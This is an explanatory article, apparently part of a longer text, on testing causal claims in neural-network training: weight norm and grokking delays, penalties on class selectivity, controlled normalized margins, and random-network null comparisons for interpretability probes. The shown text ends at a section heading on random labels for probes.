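At a learning rate of 0.001, halving the weight norm takes about 690 steps with a weight decay of 1 and 6,900 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalize had the same inverse relationship to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude.

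Enlarging the initial weights could also delay generalization. In one task, a small network had to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized slowly with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized faster with a weight decay of 1. With initial weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly in all three cases. Large initial weights also delayed generalization on 1,000 handwritten digits and, less sharply, on film reviews.

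Liu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from holding the weight norm constant. In ordinary training, the transformer's norm rose while it fitted the training data, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. They repeated the training from 0.8 times the usual norm and rescaled the weights to that norm after every step. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

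### Why the norm and the delay go together

Studies of grokking often combine four training settings. Each affects the norm, but each can also affect generalization in another way.

| Training setting | Effect on the norm | Another possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large initial weights | Start it high | Tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network's features hardly change |
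| Cross-entropy | Raises it after the network has fitted the data | The scores grow until rounding errors stop learning |
| Adam | Keeps it growing, because Adam divides each slope by its recent size and so takes full steps even when slopes are tiny | A step of a given size changes large weights by a smaller fraction |
| Weight decay | Lowers it | It holds the scores down and forces the features to change |

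With this recipe the norm first rises and then falls, and the network generalizes during the fall. This pattern fits both the mediator diagram, in which weight decay acts through the norm, and the confounder diagram, in which weight decay lowers the norm and separately causes generalization. Fixing the norm does not show which diagram is right, because it also limits the scores and stops the relative size of each step from shrinking.

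### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, dropped three of the four settings. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the 529 possible pairs. They used plain gradient descent and squared error, without weight decay. The network still generalized late even though its weight norm increased during training, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

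Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to *lazy* training, in which the weights *w* stay so close to their initial values *w*₀ that the output is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀).

This is a linear model whose features, the slopes ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*), depend only on the random initial weights. If those features are poorly suited to the task, the model can fit the training data but not new data. The network generalizes later, once its weights have moved far enough to change the features.

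To control how lazy a network is, they subtracted its initial output and multiplied the difference by a number α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data. On the handwritten digits, they kept the large initial weights that Liu and colleagues had used and lowered α, and the delay shrank smoothly until it disappeared. Lowering α also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Weight decay and α offset each other. With α at 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

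So the raw norm of the initial weights does not determine the delay by itself. However, multiplying the outputs by α has much the same effect on them as multiplying the last layer's weights by α, so the norm could still affect the delay through the scale of the outputs.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the transformer trained with AdamW departed from the linear approximation early in training but still generalized late. They conclude that a change from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

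### Cross-entropy and squared error after fitting

In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms that chooses between two classes, making every weight 26% larger multiplies both scores by 1.26³, or about 2, and changes no prediction. If the correct class scored 5 higher than the other before, it now scores 10 higher, and the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045. Increasing the weights more would lower the loss further. Squared error compares the scores with fixed targets, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, so doubling scores that are already on target raises the loss from 0 to 1.

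Once a network classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy still rewards larger weights, while squared error does not. Zhang and Louis suspected that this kind of weight growth caused the path norm to rise under Adam. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues measured the effect in networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113 (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025). After the networks had fitted the training data, the updates to their output layers pointed largely in the direction that only scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 (1 would be perfect alignment).

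#### When rounding stops learning

This growth eventually causes a numerical failure. Cross-entropy uses the *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the correct class leads by a margin *m*, the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once *m* passes about 16.6, the computed loss and its slope with respect to the correct class's score are both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

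They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs for training, test accuracy stayed at chance. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize, then stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. Using 64-bit numbers delayed both. In another test, they set the gradient for the correct class to zero from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalizing, and it stopped improving in much the same way.

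Next they replaced the exponential e^*x* in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

*s*(*x*) = *x* + 1 if *x* ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − *x*) if *x* < 0.

With this version, StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the pairs did generalize without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. This is further evidence, from networks trained with a form of cross-entropy, that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

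Their second change targets the delay. An optimiser they call ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient *g* that points along the weights *w*:

*g*⊥ = *g* − [(*w* · *g*)/(*w* · *w*)] *w*

A one-layer transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. Prieto and colleagues conclude that growth along the direction of the weights delays generalization. But with plain gradient descent, each ⊥Grad step is at right angles to the weights, so the norm hardly changes. Liu and colleagues' fixed-norm training is very similar, and an advocate of the norm explanation could cite both results as support.

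Prieto and colleagues also repeated a grokking experiment on 200 handwritten digits, with initial weights 100 times the usual size. Nearly every training example was in softmax collapse from the start. Weight decay both lowered the norm and reduced the collapse, so the norm would have fallen before the network generalized even if the rounding errors alone caused the delay.

#### Repairing the arithmetic without changing the loss

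StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also changes the loss. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rearranged the calculation so that it never adds the tiny number to 1 before computing the slope. This leaves the softmax cross-entropy loss mathematically unchanged, which isolates the effect of rounding.

On the task *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, without weight decay, the standard and repaired versions gave matching results until test accuracy reached 61%. At about step 1,250 the margin reached 16.6. Accuracy then dropped to 23% with the standard version, while the repaired version continued to 85%. The drop came from how Adam responds when slopes round to zero. Its running average of their size shrinks, so when a slope reappears, Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step.

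On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the repair raised final test accuracy from 94.3% to 100% and made the network generalize sooner for all five seeds. So rounding errors can slow or prevent generalization, but they do not explain the whole delay, because networks trained with squared error can also generalize late.

Whether the failure occurs can depend on ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by and that few papers discuss. With weight decay, the margin settles near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 at the default of 10⁻⁸, just above the 32-bit limit. At 10⁻⁷ it is about 16.1, and standard cross-entropy settles without a spike. Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

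Switching to squared error can let networks with one hidden layer generalize without weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks did not generalize in the same settings. Kumar and colleagues' modular-arithmetic network had one hidden layer and was trained with squared error, while Prieto and colleagues' had two and was trained with cross-entropy, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of loss from that of depth.

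### Is the norm a cause, one route or a by-product?

The best evidence that weight norm affects when a network generalizes comes from Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained small networks normally on addition modulo 59. The networks always generalized at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, even though the training set ranged from 30% to 65% of the pairs. At a higher weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate altered this norm by less than 1% but changed the time to generalize sevenfold. These results suggest that the norm has to reach a threshold before the network generalizes.

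An intervention showed that there was no such threshold. After the network had fitted its training data, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. These are median steps to generalization over 16 seeds:

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
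| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm, though a few seeds at 71.0 had not generalized after 30,000 steps. If training at the lower learning rate had stopped at 20,000 steps, the highest norm would have seemed to prevent generalization. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely had little effect, since training soon restored the usual norm. Holding the norm at its usual value caused no delay, so the repeated rescaling did not itself cause the delay.

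A larger norm makes each step smaller relative to the weights, but this explains little of the norm's effect on the delay. The highest norm is 1.53 times the lowest, so a step of the same size changes the weights by about a third less relative to their size. Yet increasing the learning rate eightfold at the highest norm did not halve the delay. The scale of the outputs is a more likely explanation. The network has three weight matrices, so multiplying them all by 1.53 makes the outputs roughly 3.6 times as large. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the norm high and divide the outputs by 3.6.

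Truong and colleagues limit their causal claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the function. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales activations, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the delay by at most a factor of about two. In a transformer without layer normalization, the norm again had a large effect. Their result only partly carried over to a different task, finding which few bits of an input determine the answer.

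On one view, lowering the weight norm is one sufficient route to generalization because it lets the features change, but other methods can do the same. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, emphasise the *effective learning rate*, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the norm. They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When the norm was free to change, the network needed strong weight decay to generalize quickly and reliably. When they periodically restored the initial norm, the network generalized quickly and reliably without the norm falling.

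They also trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for generalization. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed the features and led to generalization, but raising it to 0.001 did not. This is good evidence that larger steps can end the delay. It doesn't show that the norm matters only through step size, and Truong and colleagues' table is evidence against that claim.

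Adding layer normalization reversed Lyle and colleagues' result, and networks with a fixed norm failed to generalize at all. Lyle and colleagues explain that normalization made the inputs to attention too large, and that a network with a fixed norm could not shrink the relevant weights. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters restored generalization.

Theoretical work also supports a role for the weight norm in grokking, but not as the only route to it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards smaller norms among solutions that fit the data. But Truong and colleagues cite work by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights produced grokking while the norm often grew. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*,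 found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so no explanation specific to neural networks can cover every case.

The fall in weight norm could also be a by-product of generalization. Lyle and colleagues describe a proposal by Varma and colleagues that a network first finds an efficient general solution, after which weight decay can shrink the weights without harming accuracy. Truong and colleagues' intervention shows that this can't fully explain the link between norm and generalization in their networks, because holding the norm fixed changed when the networks generalized.

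*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that something other than the norm can drive generalization. The study added a loss term that rewarded internal representations matching the true structure of the task. The term raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest run generalized 2.75 times sooner than ordinary training from the same seed. Other runs with the term stalled. To test whether the higher norm caused the faster generalization, the study forced 15 ordinary cross-entropy runs to follow the same norms, epoch by epoch, from the same seeds, and none of them generalized.

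The extra term therefore helped despite the high norm. This is compatible with Truong and colleagues' finding, which predicts a very long delay for ordinary training at such norms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also compares 30 runs with matched norms and concludes that the immediate precursor of generalization is a change in the representation. That supports using the change as an early sign of generalization, but does not show that it is the cause.

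The experiments support the claim that the weight norm affects how long small networks without normalization take to generalize, probably by changing the scale of the outputs. They contradict the broader claim that networks grok because their norm falls.

### Which change tests which claim

| Study | Setting changed | Claim the change could test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Initial weights enlarged, or norm held at 0.8 times its usual initial value | A smaller norm shortens the delay | Supported, but output scale changed too |
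| Kumar and colleagues | Plain gradient descent and squared error, no weight decay | Grokking requires a falling norm | Contradicted: the norm rose |
| Kumar and colleagues | Output multiplier α, with the same initial weights | The raw initial norm determines the delay | Contradicted: lowering α removed the delay |
| Prieto and colleagues | StableMax instead of softmax, no weight decay | Grokking under cross-entropy requires weight decay | Contradicted, though StableMax also alters the loss |
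| Prieto and colleagues | Gradient along the weights removed | Growth along the weights causes the delay | Supported, but the norm was also nearly fixed |
| Barron and colleagues | Rounding repaired, loss formula unchanged | Rounding errors can block generalization | Supported: 85% accuracy against 23% |
| Lyle and colleagues | Learning rate and weight decay, with free or fixed norm | Larger relative steps can end the delay without a falling norm | Supported, but the fixed-norm result reversed with layer normalization |
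| Truong and colleagues | Norm held at four values, at several learning rates | The norm affects timing when the learning rate is fixed | Supported without layer normalization |
| *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* | Extra loss term removed, its norms replayed | The norm carries the term's benefit | Contradicted: 0 of 15 runs generalized |

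## Manipulating the internal quantity directly

Truong and colleagues learned more from holding the weight norm at chosen values than from watching it fall during ordinary training. When researchers fix a quantity directly and keep the training settings the same, the settings no longer determine the quantity, which removes the arrow between them in the confounder diagram. Any change in behaviour then comes from the quantity itself or from something else the manipulation changed.

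The weight norm is unusually easy to set, because multiplying the weights by a constant is enough. *Class selectivity*, how strongly a unit favours one class of input over the others, is harder to control. Researchers first removed selective units from trained networks and got conflicting results. Later they trained networks with an extra loss term that raised or lowered selectivity.

### The selectivity index

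A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map, whose activations the researcher averages over the image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured its selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. If a unit averages 6 for cats, 2 for dogs and 2 for birds, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0.

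Doubling a unit's activations leaves the index unchanged, so the index passes the rescaling test. Adding a constant changes it. For example, adding 10 to every activation raises the means to 16, 12 and 12 and lowers the index to 4/28, or about 0.14. When a ReLU unit's input is always positive, the next layer's biases can cancel the added 10 and leave the network's outputs unchanged. A low index therefore doesn't always mean that a unit distinguishes the classes poorly. Morcos and colleagues also note that a unit can carry some information about many classes and still score low.

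### Why removing single units gave conflicting results

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter by setting one unit's activation to zero for every input and measuring how much the test loss rose. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less.

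Depth could confound the second figure, because selectivity rises with depth while removing units does more damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer and found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. They also found that batch normalization made units less selective and networks more robust to losing units. They suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, but batch normalization is a training setting that could affect selectivity and performance separately.

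Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured accuracy on each class separately. Their network sorted scenes into 365 classes, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it would be hard to detect from overall accuracy.

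Across units, higher selectivity was associated with less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because chance makes some drops look larger than they are. But the affected classes were not random. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the units of three networks, and it used selectivity to correctly predict the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

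The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither shows whether networks need selective units. Single removals can mislead in several ways:

- **Compensation between classes.** If one class loses 20 points and ten others gain 2 points each, overall accuracy stays the same. Zhou and colleagues did find small gains in some classes.
- **Redundancy.** If two units detect beds and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either does nothing, while removing both destroys the ability. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most damaging units for a class cost it about 28 points on average, and removing ten cost more than 40.
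- **Adaptation during training.** The later layers learned their weights while the unit was present. Damage after its removal shows that this network uses the unit, not that a network trained without such units would perform worse.

Training settings also affect redundancy. Dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to one layer, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit classes. The damage also depends on the value that replaces the activation. In Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

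Removing a unit is an intervention on one network, but comparing the results across networks is still correlational. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of units from networks trained with 96 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size. Networks that withstood the removals better tended to have higher test accuracy (rank correlation 0.914). Robustness to removal is therefore a good guide for choosing among those settings, but the settings could have produced both the robustness and the accuracy.

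### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided these problems by changing selectivity while the network was still learning. The index is a smooth function of the activations almost everywhere, so gradient descent can raise or lower it like any other part of the loss. They trained image classifiers on

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity)

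with the mean taken first over the units in each layer and then over layers, so that wide layers did not dominate. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything. For each value of α they trained 20 networks with different seeds.

These are their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs:

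| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
| Below −3.5 | below 0.10 | increasingly worse |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third raised accuracy by 2 points, and reducing it by two thirds did not measurably lower accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy before and after the smaller reduction are less than 0.2 points either way, so variation between seeds does not explain the gain.

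Leavitt and Morcos found that lowering selectivity in a 20-layer residual network did not improve its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that most of the selectivity could be removed with little loss of accuracy. A 2.5-fold reduction had no effect, and a reduction of about 20-fold lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In a VGG network, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward (α = 0.1) lowered it significantly, and at α = 5 it fell to about 25%.

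These results are compatible with the finding about beds, because a trained network may depend on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network could learn to recognise them from many units that each respond to several classes. The experiments support the claim that these image classifiers can reach their usual accuracy with much less selectivity than they normally develop, but not that selectivity is equally dispensable in every layer. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity in only the last three layers, ResNet18's accuracy rose by less than half a point at best, and the CIFAR-10 network became less accurate. Penalizing it in only the first three layers helped ResNet18 and had little or no effect on the CIFAR-10 network.

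### Checking whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty without becoming less selective in any important sense. Suppose unit A averages 4 for cats and 0 for dogs and birds, while unit B averages 4 for dogs and 0 for the other two. Both have a selectivity of 1. Now replace them with two units that compute A + B and A − B + 4:

| | Cats | Dogs | Birds | Selectivity |
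|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A − B + 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 |

Both units are now less selective, but the selective signal has only moved from single units to a combination of them. The next layer can still recover A exactly by adding the two units' activations, subtracting 4 and halving the result.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of activations differ, ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. Networks trained from different seeds always differ somewhat, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distances among the 20 penalized networks (190 pairs) as a baseline for the distances between those networks and the 20 ordinary ones (400 pairs). If the penalty had only mixed the units linearly, the two sets of distances would have been similar. The distances to ordinary networks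 were larger at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18.

That result shows that the penalty changed more than the arrangement of the units, but the change could have been in something other than selectivity. Their second check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, they used one set of images to find the rotation of the activations that gave the highest selectivity, then measured selectivity after that rotation on another set. This measurement fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

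Leavitt and Morcos call this value an upper bound, but it is an estimate, because a numerical search can miss the best rotation. The value hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so selective combinations of units remained close to the output even in networks whose individual units had become much less selective.

### When the intervention happens

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks develop selectivity if they can do without most of it. It reports measurements of selectivity throughout training in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. In most of these layers, removing the most selective units did more damage during that period than later, but removing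 random units did even more.

They then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers with a strength of α = −20, starting at different times and using five seeds for each of the main comparisons. Networks penalized from the start (epoch 0) had clearly lower accuracy, while those penalized from epoch 1 or epoch 5 did almost as well as ordinary networks. The harm came from suppressing selectivity during the first epoch.

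This qualifies the earlier conclusion, because a network that ends training with little selectivity may still have benefited from it at the beginning. A weaker penalty of −1, which gave Leavitt and Morcos their largest gain, made little difference even when it began at epoch 0. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the strong penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by about epoch 20. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs lowered accuracy, even at α = 1.

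The strong penalty may have done harm because it was large, rather than because it reduced selectivity. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about ln 1,000, or 6.9. With α at −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, so the penalty would be nearly as large as the task loss. Any extra term of that size might disrupt the first epoch.

### Setting the normalized margin

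With some quantities, the researcher can choose the value itself instead of pushing it up or down. A classifier's *margin* on a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Multiplying the weights makes the margin larger without changing any prediction, so theorists divide it by the size of the weights and the input:

normalized margin = margin / (product of the layers' weight norms × length of the input)

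Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies both the margin and the product of the layers' weight norms by 8, so their ratio, the normalized margin, stays the same. Some theories predict that networks with larger normalized margins generalize better.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, fixed all three parts of the formula. They rescaled every input to the same length and reset each layer's weight norm after every training step. They also replaced cross-entropy with squared error and gave the correct class a target score of α and the others a target of 0, so a network that fits its data perfectly has a margin of exactly α. (This α is unrelated to the strength of the selectivity penalty.)

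Farhang and colleagues first looked for cases where a larger margin does not come with better generalization. Earlier work had found smaller margins in networks trained on random labels, which cannot generalize, than in networks trained on true labels. They reproduced this with 1,000 handwritten digits, using a normalization based on spectral norms. They then fixed the weight norms and set a target of 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true ones. The network trained on random labels now had larger normalized margins than the network trained on true labels, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

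Another experiment compared pairs of networks trained to have nearly the same margins on the same 500 digits. One network in each pair also had to fit 1,000 other digits with random labels. That network reached 35% accuracy on new digits, while the other reached 81%. A large normalized margin is therefore not enough for good generalization.

Both experiments used wrong labels to force bad solutions, so they don't show whether margin matters in ordinary training. To find out, Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on correctly labelled digits and varied the normalized margin in three ways: by changing the size of the initial weights, the target α without fixing the weight norms, and α with the norms fixed. Larger normalized margins gave higher accuracy in all three cases, and the three accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against normalized margin.

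This agreement is better evidence than any one of the curves. Changing the initial weights and changing the target each have side effects that the other does not, so a side effect specific to one method would have made the curves differ. A side effect common to all three methods could still explain the result. Each method changes how large the targets are relative to the outputs of the random initial network, which can also affect how much the network's features change in training.

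Farhang and colleagues propose an explanation using a Gaussian process model of very wide networks. In this model, the prediction for a new input is the sum of a signal proportional to the target margin and random variation whose size depends on the weights. A larger margin makes the signal larger relative to the variation. Averaging several networks should have the same effect because it shrinks the variation. Averaging four networks halves the variation, which should help as much as doubling the margin. In tests on odd and even digits, averages of many small-margin networks matched the accuracy of single large-margin networks.

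Normalized margin therefore appears to affect generalization in small networks trained on correct labels, but it doesn't determine generalization by itself. Other single measures have similar limits. Cheng and colleagues tested eight, and none ordered networks by generalization gap consistently across settings.

### What else a penalty changes

A penalty changes the course of training as well as the quantity it targets. ResNet18 normally took about 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but took up to 51 when selectivity was moderately penalized or rewarded. Leavitt and Morcos reduced this problem by testing each network at the epoch where it did best on separate validation images, so that a network would not score worse just because it learned more slowly.

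A sham penalty would be a stronger control. The researcher could compute the selectivity index with the images randomly assigned to classes, then scale the resulting penalty so that it changes the weights as much as the real one does. If the sham penalty applied from epoch 0 hurt ResNet-50 as badly as the real one, the harm that Ranadive and colleagues found would come from disrupting the first epoch. If it did little harm, the case for early selectivity would be much stronger.

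A penalty can also duplicate what the optimiser or another training setting already does. For example, batch normalization lowers selectivity and large learning rates lower sharpness, so adding a penalty on either quantity may change it very little. If accuracy then stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the quantity doesn't matter. Researchers should report how much the quantity changed, and repeat the test with the overlapping setting changed or switched off. The same precaution applies to sharpness-aware minimization.

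Duplication can also create a false benefit. Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 with 4,096 images per batch at a learning rate of 0.1, the same rate Ranadive and colleagues used for ResNet-50 with 256 images per batch. If 0.1 was too low for such large batches, the selectivity penalty may have gained its 2 points by making up for a poorly tuned baseline. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately with and without the penalty would test this.

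The hardest problem is that a penalty can change several quantities at once. Rewarding selectivity in the CIFAR-10 network left many ReLU units permanently inactive, which could have lowered accuracy by making the network effectively smaller. Leavitt and Morcos switched to leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through for negative inputs. No units became permanently inactive, but accuracy barely recovered, so inactive units were not the main cause of the drop.

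Leavitt and Morcos also considered whether units had become selective by staying silent for nearly all images. At α = 0.7, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already dropped by 5%, yet most units still responded to over 80% of images. In the 2021 version of their paper, they tested whether the reward kept units tied to the class they responded to most at the start, by phasing in the reward over the first five epochs. This reduced the harm slightly but did not remove it.

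A more general control is to target the same property with a different measure. The 2021 version also penalized *d′*, the difference between the two mean activations divided by the typical spread of the activations around them. Adding a constant to a unit's activations lowers the selectivity index but leaves *d′* unchanged, so a network cannot satisfy this penalty merely by shifting its activations. Raising *d′* quickly reduced accuracy and lowering it had modest effects, much as with the index. But lowering *d′* did not improve ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, so the 2-point gain depends on the measure. The finding that networks can function with much less selectivity holds for both.

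## Comparing with random networks, random labels and random directions

The sham selectivity penalty is a *null comparison*, which runs the same analysis on something known to lack the mechanism. Most null comparisons need no retraining, so they also work for networks that are too expensive to retrain.

Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, tells positive film reviews from negative ones with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If a probe on an untrained network also reaches 70%, the score is no evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment in training. If the probe on the untrained network reaches only 55%, training has added something the probe can use, though it may not be a representation of sentiment. A null comparison like this can rule out one explanation, but it can't show that the researcher's own explanation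 is right.

The best comparison depends on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out:

| Comparison | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture and inputs | The result needs no training |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | Also the sizes of the weights | The result comes from the scale of the weights |
| Random later layers, trained word vectors | What the network knows about single words | The later layers add nothing |
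| Random labels | The network, its activations and the probe | The probe could learn any labelling |
| Random directions of equal length | The network and the size of the change | Any change of that size would have the same effect |

Shuffling matters because trained weights differ from starting weights in size as well as arrangement. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a similar control, drawing new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On several measures, these networks resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with their original starting weights did. Researchers who compare a trained network only with its starting weights could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

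The comparison must also be able to change the result. Randomly rotating a layer's activations scrambles the neurons, so it is a good test of claims about single neurons. It is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation and score exactly as before.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

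*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives every weight in the language model BERT a random value, feeds in 300 sentences from film reviews and averages the activations over each sentence. It then takes the principal components of each layer, the directions in which the activations vary most, and correlates each with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance.

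The correlations are the easier problem. If someone tests 500 unrelated quantities at the 5% level, about 25 will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each quantity would need a p-value below 0.0001. According to the paper, its correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

A probe can detect sentiment in an untrained network's activations because they retain information that was already in the input. The network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average of these vectors over a sentence partly reveals which words it contains. The probe can then learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

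The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation appears by chance among hundreds of tests | More data and runs, and a correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best linear probe fits badly because the network stores the property in a nonlinear form | Reporting how badly the best explanation fits |
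| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Interventions that separate them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it | Comparison with random networks |

Correcting for multiple tests removes only chance correlations, which are a form of estimation error. Comparing with random networks helps with much of the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Neither method resolves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

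Its example is a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 never changes the output, so the explanation that A produces the output and the explanation that B does fit equally well. Both are incomplete. If the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which an explanation based on B alone cannot predict. Setting B to 1 has the same effect, which an explanation based on A alone cannot predict.

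To turn the comparison with random networks into a test, a researcher runs the analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones, then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. This makes the probe, applied to averaged activations, poor evidence that BERT encodes sentiment. BERT may still encode it, since the gap between the trained and random networks grew in later layers.

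When the probe classified words by part of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since part of speech can often be inferred from the word itself.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained model's word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on that baseline, and by the last layer the improvement was far too large to be chance. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited it with geographic information that was mostly already in the word vectors.

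### Random labels for probes

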